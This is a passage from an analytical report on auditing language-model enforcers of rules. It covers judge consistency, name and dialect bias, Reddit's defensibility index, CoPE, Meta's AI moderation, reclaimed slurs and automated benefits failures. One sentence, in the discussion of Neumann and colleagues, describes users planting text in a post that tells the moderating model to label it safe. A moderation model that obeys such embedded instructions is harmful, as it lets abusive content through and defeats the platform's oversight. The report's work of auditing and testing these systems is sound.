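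Consistency also depends on the form of the question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same instructions in different words. Rewording lowered agreement more than repeating the same instructions did, by 3 to 6 percentage points when judges chose between two answers and by 18 points when they gave a rating from 1 to 5. Ratings remained the least stable even after the researchers reduced the scale to two grades. An enforcer that scores posts for harassment and removes those above a cut-off may therefore be less consistent than one that answers whether each post breaks the rule.

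Rewording a policy doesn't always change a model's labels much. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models versions of Bluesky's policy with different levels of detail, 95 to 96 percent of the labels stayed the same.

An AI enforcer that gives the same verdict when a case is repeated may still change it when the material is reordered. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight models chose between pairs of answers. Repeating 100 pairs changed no verdicts, but swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. An auditor should therefore test the enforcer with the claimant's letter before the official's notes, and again with the letter after them.

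### Names and dialects

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on ten kinds of decision, including insurance claims and content removal, by changing details that should not affect the outcome. Changing a name or other demographic detail flipped 2.2 percent of decisions, changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8 percent, and restating the same facts more positively or negatively flipped 5.0 percent. But changing only punctuation or a synonym also flipped about 5 percent, so the 2.2 percent figure doesn't show bias or rule it out.

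Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why a count of flips is a poor test for bias. They call the flip rate under pure repetition the instability floor. For the clinical agent they studied most closely it was 8.7 percent, and across six models it ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. If changing the name shifts the probability of approval by *δ*, then

expected flip rate = average floor for the two names + *δ*².

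Suppose the agency's enforcer approves a borderline letter 55 percent of the time under one name and 45 percent under another. Submitting the letter twice under the same name gives different answers 49.5 percent of the time. Submitting it once under each name gives different answers 50.5 percent of the time, a difference that an auditor would probably never notice. To detect the bias, the auditor should also count how often each name is favoured when the answers differ. In 1,000 pairs with one letter under each name, about 303 would favour the first name and 203 the second, whereas an unbiased enforcer would produce a roughly even split.

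A test for dialect bias also needs a control for informal writing in general. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding particles from several varieties of English changed about 12 percent of a Llama model's verdicts and about 2 percent of those from the most robust model, a GPT. Ordinary social media filler had nearly the same effect. An auditor who tested only dialect might therefore mistake a general weakness with informal writing for prejudice against one group, though a claimant who writes that way is worse off in either case.

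The policy owner has to decide which traits are irrelevant. A platform that lets people reclaim slurs aimed at their own group can't ignore who is speaking.

### New models and silent updates

An AI enforcer can change even when the agency using it changes nothing. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek every two weeks. It prompts them to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records what they refuse. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, with no announced policy change.

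The agency should keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it on a schedule, whether or not the supplier announces an update. It should also store every answer, because old versions become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study.

### What agreement is worth

Percentages of agreement flatter systems that rarely flag anything. Suppose two moderation systems each flag 5 percent of posts and agree on 94 percent. If they had flagged posts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

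κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The score here is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It is low because each system flags 50 out of 1,000 posts, but only 20 of those are the same posts.

*Not Self-Decidable* found that kappa depends heavily on the material. Pairs of models from a panel of four scored between 0.92 and 0.99 where the answers were clear, and between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. No model was consistently the strictest, so an agency couldn't solve the problem by choosing the most cautious one. Human experts can agree just as little. The paper cites field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which agreement was between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three, despite the manual's explicit criteria.

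The gap between raw agreement and kappa can depend on how ties are counted, as well as on chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with people and found that 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48 on one benchmark. They attribute the gap to chance, but if two answers are equally common, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Their raw agreement figure excludes ties. If their kappa calculation included them, that would explain much of the gap.

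An auditor also needs to test enough cases before concluding that an enforcer is consistent. If an enforcer's true flip rate were 1 percent, the probability of seeing no flips in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. On a platform that makes 10 million decisions a day, 1 percent is still 100,000 decisions.

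The trials have to be independent. An auditor who runs 30 letters through the AI ten times each gets 300 answers, but learns little about how it handles other letters.

### Reddit's alternative to agreement

Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary validation can make a model look mistaken when it disagrees with a human moderator, even if the rule permits both outcomes. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a study released in April by two Reddit employees, instead evaluates whether a decision is defensible, meaning that someone can derive it from the written rules, whether or not a particular moderator would have made it.

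They examined more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model had made offline. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as auditor. It received the post, Reddit's rules, the community's own rules and past decisions, and the proposed decision to remove or approve. It had to cite a rule and say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. Only then did it classify the proposed decision as clearly authorised, plausibly supported by an unclear rule, or indefensible. The answers produce two scores:

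- The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two classes. The target is at least 90 percent.
- The Ambiguity Index is the share of decisions whose opposite the rules could also support. The target is at most 15 percent. Despite its name, it covers vagueness as well as ambiguity.

In a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, the model's F1 score against human labels was 45.7 percent, but its Defensibility Index was 92.3 percent. The gap was smaller in a second sample of 19,899 decisions with more contested cases, where the scores were 54.3 and 87.3 percent. The auditor found that about 80 percent of the decisions counted as the model's missed violations were defensible. It also found that in about 6 percent of decisions, the model and the human agreed on an outcome that no rule supported.

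The choice of measures inflates the gap. F1 excludes harmless posts that both the model and the human left alone, while the Defensibility Index counts every decision. In the contested sample, the model and the humans disagreed on 6,760 decisions and agreed on the remaining 66 percent. The gap is 33 points when the index is compared with F1, but 21 points when it is compared with this agreement rate. That is still large enough to mislead a platform that retrains its model on every disagreement.

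O'Herlihy and Català then tested how much of the ambiguity came from the rules. They had the auditor assess 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community for asking and answering questions, under three versions of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, the Ambiguity Index was 18.2 percent. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced it to 8.8 percent, and the full text with exceptions reduced it to 7.4 percent. The Defensibility Index rose only from 97.4 to 98.1 percent. For removals, almost all the reduction in ambiguity came from adding the short descriptions and examples, which lowered it from 32.0 to 10.2 percent.

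A policy owner could easily act on that by adding a sentence and an example to each rule. But the experiment had no control that added text without clarifying the rules, so some of the drop may have occurred because the model sounds more certain when it has more text to cite.

### The Governance Gate

O'Herlihy and Català also propose a rule, the Governance Gate, that lets a model act alone only in communities that meet both targets and have at least 25 audited decisions. People decide cases from other communities. In a simulation on 109,186 decisions, the rule let the model handle 78.6 percent of them, and the researchers report that it reduced risk by 64.9 percent.

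That last figure apparently also counts errors that the model avoided by making fewer decisions. The share of automated decisions that the auditor called indefensible fell from 5.66 to 2.72 percent, a smaller drop of 52 percent. Out of 1,000 decisions, the ungated model would make about 57 indefensible ones. The gated model would handle 786 and make about 21 indefensible ones. People would decide the other 214, and the calculation leaves out any mistakes they would make.

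The minimum of 25 decisions is also too low. Even if all 25 were defensible, the true rate of indefensible decisions could be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would miss the target. The gate also applies to whole communities, so it would automate an unusually hard case in a community whose cases are mostly easy.

Reddit had not put any of this into production. No decision in the study affected a live post, so nobody knows how moderators or users would respond to the gate.

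### A model decides what is defensible

The auditor, Gemini, is the weakest part of the method. If it accepts bad arguments, the Defensibility Index will be high for the wrong reason. O'Herlihy and Català compared its ratings with those of 121 people and found a correlation of 0.66, but those people rated only 30 cases. In one calibration exercise, the same Gemini model both made the decisions and audited them.

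An auditor biased towards the moderation model would have given its decisions a high Defensibility Index, as this auditor did. In one reply to this worry, they wrongly argue that the index would have been low. The r/AskReddit experiment is a better reply because it shows that the auditor's judgments depend on the content of the rules, but it can't show that the auditor interprets them correctly.

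We learn more from planted cases. The researchers gave the system 123 decisions that they had reversed and 77 with false justifications. Combining the auditor's confidence signals with a check that the cited rule existed caught 93.5 percent of the reversed decisions and 70.1 percent of the false justifications. The false justifications it missed tended to stretch a real rule about subjective content, which is the mistake an enforcer of vague rules is most likely to make.

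The auditor was also inconsistent. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested decisions, half of which they had chosen because earlier verdicts had flipped. For 44 of the decisions, the auditor gave a verdict of indefensible in between 10 and 90 percent of runs. O'Herlihy and Català attribute this mainly to unclear rules, because making the model's output more random changed the pattern little. Even so, if a platform audited each of those decisions only once, the results would depend partly on chance. The platform could run several auditors from different suppliers and have the policy owner classify a few hundred decisions without seeing the auditors' answers.

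Even with a perfect auditor, the index measures only whether the rules permit each decision, not whether the enforcer is consistent. If the rules support both removing an insult and leaving it up, an enforcer that tossed a coin would score 100 percent on defensibility. A platform needs the repeat test to find out whether two users who posted the same insult got the same result.

### Scoring the rule itself

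A policy owner can also look for trouble before any enforcer applies the rule. DELTA, which Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, introduced in October, measures how far people disagree about what a policy permits. Like Reddit's index, it uses "ambiguity" for vagueness too. Each rater considers a case and says whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. The two answers combine into a judgment of 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited, or 0.5 if they point in different directions. If the average judgment is *x*, the score for the case is

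4*x*(1 − *x*).

A policy's DELTA score is the average of the scores for its cases. Scores run from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when judgments are evenly balanced. A case with an average judgment of 0.6 scores 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. The entropy measure that He and colleagues used behaves similarly, but DELTA also divides neatly into doubt within raters and disagreement between them.

Suppose ten raters judge whether the agency's policy excuses the woman who could have caught a later bus. If six say yes and four say no, the average is 0.6, the whole 0.96 is disagreement between raters, and the agency has to choose a side. If two say yes and eight can't tell, the average is still 0.6, but 0.80 of the score is doubt within raters and only 0.16 is disagreement between them. In that case, the agency probably needs to add guidance about buses to its policy.

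Human raters are expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models invent the cases and rate them. To validate it, they wrote 20 university speech policies and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. The simulated ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. That correlation is moderate and comes from one topic in one country, but the simulation did far better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

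The agency can use the scores to compare two drafts of "good cause" on the same cases, but not to compare its policy with another agency's, because a policy scores higher when it is tested on harder cases or more divided raters. Public disagreement may also come from dislike of a policy's results, which clearer wording won't fix. In four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements won no more support across opposing groups than clearer ones, which is some evidence against a common defence of unclear wording. The public wrote those statements, so the result may not hold for legislators who bargain over a text.

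### Steady errors and outside auditors

The enforcer that refused 30 claimants because they hadn't phoned might pass nearly every test in this audit. It gave the same answer each time, perhaps whatever the name or wording, and other models might read the rule the same way. A simpler form of this problem is a judge that always chooses the first answer, which would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found a partial version of this bias in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, yet they favoured answers in one position by more than 10 percentage points over an even split.

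Only the planted cases can expose such an error, and only if someone with authority over the rule provides their answers. Answers copied from past decisions would make the 30 refusals look correct. The policy owner should decide the planted cases from scratch and hide the answers from whoever builds the enforcer.

An outside auditor needs access to the whole system in use, including its instructions, its store of precedents and the software that reads the model's answers, because testing the model alone misses a lot. Weng and colleagues excluded malformed answers when they calculated the 7.6 percent flip rate for Gemini 3 Flash, and counting those answers as flips would have raised the rate to 26.6 percent. For a claimant, an unreadable answer may mean a missed payment. The auditor also needs the exact model version and settings, a dated record of every change to them, and a random sample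 of real decisions, including ones nobody appealed.

Dai and colleagues could monitor chatbots without permission because anyone can send them a question, but nobody outside a benefits agency can query its enforcer. Claimants' files are also confidential, and good tests cost money. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a proposal for public bodies to act as independent testers of AI in legal work, which would also suit benefits enforcement. One candidate is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already tests facial recognition systems. Such a body could run the seven tests on real files and publish the counts without releasing anyone's letter.

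## Content moderation

A platform applies a ban on harassment to a post in several steps. The public standard prohibits harassment. Internal guidance for reviewers, which is usually much longer, defines what counts, such as an unprovoked insult about a stranger's looks but not one traded in an argument. A platform that uses a language model also needs a version of the policy for the model's prompt. The model processes the post with that version and returns a label, such as "harassment" or "no violation". Another rule sets the sanction for each label, which may be a warning screen, removal or a suspended account. The user can then appeal.

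Users normally see only the public standard and the sanction. The platform can change which insults it removes by rewriting its internal guidance or the agent's prompt, without changing the public standard.

### Why reviewers had so little discretion

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) write in *CoPE* that front-line reviewers, who decide most of the cases that reach a person, are largely not allowed to use discretion. A platform earns very little from each post, so it can afford to consider only a tiny fraction of them carefully. It may also employ thousands of reviewers, who would each interpret a word like "degrading" differently. Policy teams therefore write black-and-white rules for the front line, add instructions for new edge cases as they appear, and leave judgment to the small teams that handle escalations. Older moderation software depends on the same rules, because engineers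 train it to predict what the reviewers would decide.

Kaplow's argument for precise rules applies to content moderation, which involves an enormous number of cases, but such rules have the drawback he described. A code that lists forbidden insults will miss new ones and flag two friends who are joking.

The argument for checklists weakens when a model can read the policy itself. A single model doesn't have to be kept consistent with thousands of other moderators, so a platform could give it a broad standard and explain the purpose. The policy also becomes easier to change. A platform that decided to allow insults between friends once had to collect new examples and retrain its classifier, but now it can edit a sentence. However, a model may interpret a broad standard differently when someone rewords it, and users can't predict its interpretation. Chakrabarti and Willner, who work at the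 moderation company Zentropi, gave their model even more exact policies instead of more discretion.

### Models that take a policy as input

The CoPE model reads a written policy together with a post and outputs only 0 or 1. The developers trained it on contradictory examples to stop it from relying on a general idea of hate speech. One policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same post then has a different correct label under each policy, so the model has to read the policy to get both right.

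This method needs policies that give clear answers, so the developers tested each draft. They had a language model reword the draft without changing its meaning. A moderation tool built on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both versions. People examined only the posts on which the labels differed, then corrected the labels and clarified the policy. The developers repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

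The table gives CoPE's results in percent, with GPT-4o's F1 score for comparison. Ethos is a collection of hate speech from outside the project.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| Incivility | 93 | 87 | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 88 |
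| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 30 |

These are strong results for CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters and can run on one consumer graphics card, although GPT-4o is now an old model. CoPE's lead disappeared on Ethos, which suggests that it partly learned its developers' way of writing and applying policies. It did worst on harassment, where about three in ten of the posts it flagged did not break the rules. GPT-4o wrongly flagged no posts for harassment, but it caught only 17 percent of the violations.

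Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether harassment is inherently harder or their data were inconsistent. They made the task easier by leaving out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. Moderators often need to know whether an insult was a joke, so the results mainly show that a small model can follow a clear policy. The 0.9 threshold is also weaker evidence of clarity than it seems. The procedure compared one tool's labels under two wordings, although the paper describes the threshold as agreement among human readers. A different model might still interpret both wordings another way.

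OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from 2025, also takes a policy as input. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons over the developer's written policy before returning a label and an explanation. CoPE gives no explanation, so it takes little enough compute to run on every post, but users have no reasoning to dispute. A platform could screen posts with a model like CoPE and use one like gpt-oss-safeguard for those it might remove.

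### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. Meta did not call the systems language models in its announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) did.

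All of Meta's examples involved scams, impersonation, stolen accounts or sexual solicitation. The rules for most of these are fairly clear, and the hard part is noticing the facts, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password. Meta gave no results for harassment or hate speech, where people disagree about the rules.

The *Financial Times* reported in June that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The figure is a share of review work, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, suggests it is a share of staff. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*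 (2026) adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. When users don't appeal a wrongful removal, there is no such decision to train on, so their cases can't correct the model.

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been a mess. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down legitimate posts, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that some "skeleton teams" had lost half or more of their staff and that users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed.

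Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier monthly rate. The numbers are a good reason to investigate, but they don't measure how often the AI is wrong, because the group can count only the cases it hears about, some of the takedowns may have been justified, and part of the period came before the March announcement.

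### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual violations. Both figures had already appeared in the June reports, so they may not describe the system the employees complained about in November.

The statement doesn't give the human error rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91 percent of enforcement on Facebook was correct at the end of June. If human reviewers also make nine mistakes in every 100 removals, a model that makes 13 percent fewer would make about eight. Meta doesn't say who the human reviewers were. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta compares models with its most experienced reviewers before using them, but the 13 percent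 could instead come from a comparison with ordinary contractors, who presumably make more mistakes. Meta also doesn't say who decided which answers were mistakes, or which policies and languages the tests covered.

Meta's figure is an average, which matters most for the complaint about languages. Suppose a tenth of the decisions involve poorly covered languages, and human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than people in the well-covered languages and 50 percent more in the others, it still makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall. Meta's figure and its employees' complaint could therefore both be accurate.

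Meta's other published numbers are somewhat reassuring. The share of correct enforcement on Instagram rose while Meta was introducing the new systems, from 87 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, to about 92 percent by the end of June 2026. But this too is a global average. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, though 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

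An outsider could settle much of this dispute with error rates for each policy and language. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked for something similar soon after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results so that people could see how the models performed across cultures and conflict zones. They also welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material.

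On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how any company should use language models for moderation. In its call for evidence, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how such systems compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, when they should escalate a post, and how outsiders should audit them. The Board can draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, which should make its advice better informed but may prevent it from publishing the numbers others would need to check its conclusions. As of early December, the Board does not appear to have published a report from the inquiry.

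### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, so the same word can be an attack or a friendly greeting, depending on who says it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs against women, Black people and gay men. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post. By majority vote, they considered the slur reclaimed in about 59 percent of the posts and derogatory in the rest.

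Four of the nine systems were built for moderation, four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and the ninth was Perspective API, an older moderation tool that is being retired. Their agreement with the community's judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. On the slur against Black people, the highest kappa was 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59 percent of the time, and only two systems beat that, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

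Systems built for moderation did not differ consistently from other systems. Individual systems varied so much that whether a post containing reclaimed language stayed up could depend mainly on which supplier the platform had chosen. Some systems couldn't be corrected through the prompt because their policies were fixed in training.

Adding definitions raised the F1 scores of four systems by 0.11 to 0.27 and lowered the scores of two. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy, and its score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, the model probably distinguished the two uses a little but also became more likely to miss real abuse. Chance and Chang instead call the change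 a uniform shift that didn't help the model tell the two uses apart.

The definitions had a stronger effect on the models' explanations. These often repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and they used terms from the definition of reclaimed use even when the model had labelled the post derogatory. A model can therefore repeat the right clause without applying it well.

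These results probably understate how well current models would do. GPT-4o and the other models date from 2024 or earlier, and WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The comparison with human annotators was also unequal, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group in question, while the task that Chance and Chang describe for the models includes no such assumption. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgment.

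A moderation system on a real platform usually doesn't know whether an author belongs to the group a post refers to. The platform can't decently ask users to prove their race or sexuality, but it can show the model the rest of the conversation. The policy owner also has to say what the model should assume when it still can't tell who is speaking. Assuming that the author is an outsider will silence many of the people the rule is meant to protect, but assuming that the author is a member gives abusers an easy excuse.

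### Are the rules enough?

Neumann and colleagues argue, partly on technical grounds, that a community can't hand over its moderation to a model by putting its rules in a prompt. Instructions from the model's developer override a platform's policy if the two conflict. Users can also try to manipulate the model, for example by writing a post that tells it to label the post safe.

Neumann and colleagues' deeper objection is that moderation involves more than applying rules. Volunteers who run an online community argue about hard cases, hear complaints and revise the rules as members' habits change. Once a model decides the cases, the volunteers lose the practice that taught them what the rules should be. They may also start rewriting the rules to suit what the model applies most reliably. And a model can't be held accountable for its decisions, so Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should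 only assist human moderators.

The best reply to objections against AI moderation is that many communities can't realistically moderate everything themselves. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that small communities can't afford large moderation systems, and that a cheap model that works with any policy lets them enforce their own standards instead of adopting a big platform's. Communities can also try different wordings and see what each would remove. The technical worries can be partly tested, too. In the Bluesky study, for instance, more and less detailed versions of the policy produced mostly the same labels.

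Neumann and colleagues' objection is weaker on large platforms, because the front-line reviewers whom a model replaces were mostly forbidden to deliberate. Accountability also doesn't require a person to make every decision. A moderator can be accountable for a spam filter without reading all the spam, if they can inspect and reverse its decisions and change its rules.

The reply doesn't fully answer the worry about lost practice, and that worry seems right about communities run by volunteers. The moderators' unwritten understanding of a rule often matters more than its text, and they can't put into a prompt what they haven't yet noticed. Such a community could let a model handle spam and obvious abuse but keep appeals, close calls and a random sample of ordinary posts for its moderators. They would decide far fewer cases but would still see where the rules no longer fit. Neumann and colleagues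 don't test whether moderators lose their skills, and an experiment on this would be worthwhile.

### Sanctions, reasons and the benefit of the doubt

Platforms have a wider range of mild, reversible sanctions than most enforcers do. If a model classifies a crude insult as probable harassment, the platform can put the post behind a warning screen and remove the screen if the user's appeal succeeds. Suspending an account is much harsher, because the user loses contacts, an audience and perhaps an income. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but that protects only the users who appeal. A platform should also have a person approve any suspension based on a vague rule before it takes effect. Suspensions for scams needn't wait for approval, because the rule is usually clear and a day's delay may cost victims their savings.

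The notice to the user should quote the clause that the model applied and explain how the model interpreted it. A user who is told only "You broke our Community Standards" doesn't know what to dispute. If the notice says "We removed this under the clause on unprovoked insults, and we count a single message", she can reply that the person the model took for a stranger is her sister. The Digital Services Act requires specific reasons in the EU, and the Reddit study suggests that short descriptions and examples make clauses less ambiguous. The platform should also rerun some cases without the cited fact, to test whether the stated reason is the real one.

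Being able to restore removed posts protects political speech less well than other speech. A platform can restore a post about a candidate after the election, but by then the post has lost most of its value. The policy owner should therefore treat wrongful removal of political posts as more harmful. If it is treated as nine times as harmful as a missed violation, instead of four times, the probability of a violation required to remove a post without review rises from 80 to 90 percent.

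The policy owner must also decide whether a model should presume that unclear content breaks the rules. Meta doesn't presume this, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato criticises the Oversight Board for recommending, in a case about immigration to Germany, that Meta should. The Board's approach has some merit, because people who want to spread hatred often word it ambiguously on purpose. But in political argument, a model that follows this approach will also remove a lot of honest disagreement about policy.

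Poorly covered languages need similar caution because nobody knows how often the model is wrong in them. A model can accept text in a language without understanding its slang or insults, so Meta's 98 percent measures coverage rather than accuracy. Before a model removes posts on its own in any language, the platform should have fluent speakers decide a few hundred cases in that language and compare their decisions with the model's. If the platform can't find enough speakers for this test, it also won't have enough to hear appeals.

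## Benefits eligibility

When a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, someone may miss the rent, whereas a platform can restore a wrongly removed post the next day, usually with little loss to the user. The agency's rules also vary much more in precision than a platform's, often within one programme.

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has both precise and vague rules. In most states a single adult qualifies with an income of up to $22,024 in 2026, according to Doctors for America's *Implementing New Medicaid Work Requirements*. Under a 2025 law, many of these adults will also have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service. Both of these tests are numerical, but the law exempts people who are "medically frail", which can't be decided by a number alone. Other programmes also rely on vague terms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme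 mainly for people over 65, pays only for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary", and welfare and unemployment offices have to decide whether someone has "good cause".

An income limit, like a speed limit, is easy to automate only after someone has established the right figure and decided which weeks it covers.

### Why an appeal can come too late

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The court reasoned that a mistaken cut-off could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits, partly because people don't have to be poor to receive them.

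The reasoning in *Goldberg* applies to any benefit that people live on. Back payments can't undo an eviction, and a patient who skipped treatment while uninsured has no medical bill to refund. Wrongful payments also do harm, but the public bears the cost of each one, and the agency can count and plan for that cost.

### Three older systems that lost discretion

In each of the three best-known failures in automated benefits, officials removed a judgment that the law required or allowed, and software then applied the result to thousands of people. None of the three involved a language model.

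Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Under state law, claimants committed fraud only if they knowingly gave false information, so the agency had to determine their intent. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system treated them as having committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It later reviewed 22,427 fully automated fraud findings and reversed 93 percent of them. Of roughly 31,000 other findings in which staff had taken some part, about 44 percent were also wrong.

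The software did the matching, mailing and deciding, but officials had chosen to treat silence as proof of intent. The second error rate also suggests that adding a person would not have solved the problem.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, got recipients' incomes wrong. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when he claimed benefits. Averaging gives him A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so he seems to have hidden income while unemployed, although he reported everything correctly. Officials used to investigate such discrepancies, but the scheme made recipients disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

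In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The division by 26 was accurate, but the officials who used an average in place of evidence were at fault, as were those who continued after the warning.

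In the Netherlands, parents who claimed childcare benefit had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't document the last €200 might therefore owe €12,000. Officials believed the law gave them no discretion over the amount, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce the amount. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

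Software played a smaller part in this than people often suppose. A risk model helped choose which applications officials would examine, and the Dutch data protection authority found that it had unlawfully used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. This was discriminatory and affected who was investigated. But the demands that ruined families came from the all-or-nothing reading, and would have ruined the same families if clerks had picked the files by hand.

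A language model might have avoided some of these mistakes. It can read a letter explaining that a job ended in June, which the Australian scheme could not. But it would not correct an instruction to treat silence as fraud, and it would probably apply a harsh reading of the rules as faithfully as the Dutch officials did.

### Paying a vendor for refusals

The largest current experiment in using AI to apply the "reasonable and necessary" standard is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states on January 1, 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state. The companies review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

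Formally, the AI doesn't refuse any requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the company to have a clinician review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before refusing it on medical grounds. Approvals don't require this review. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

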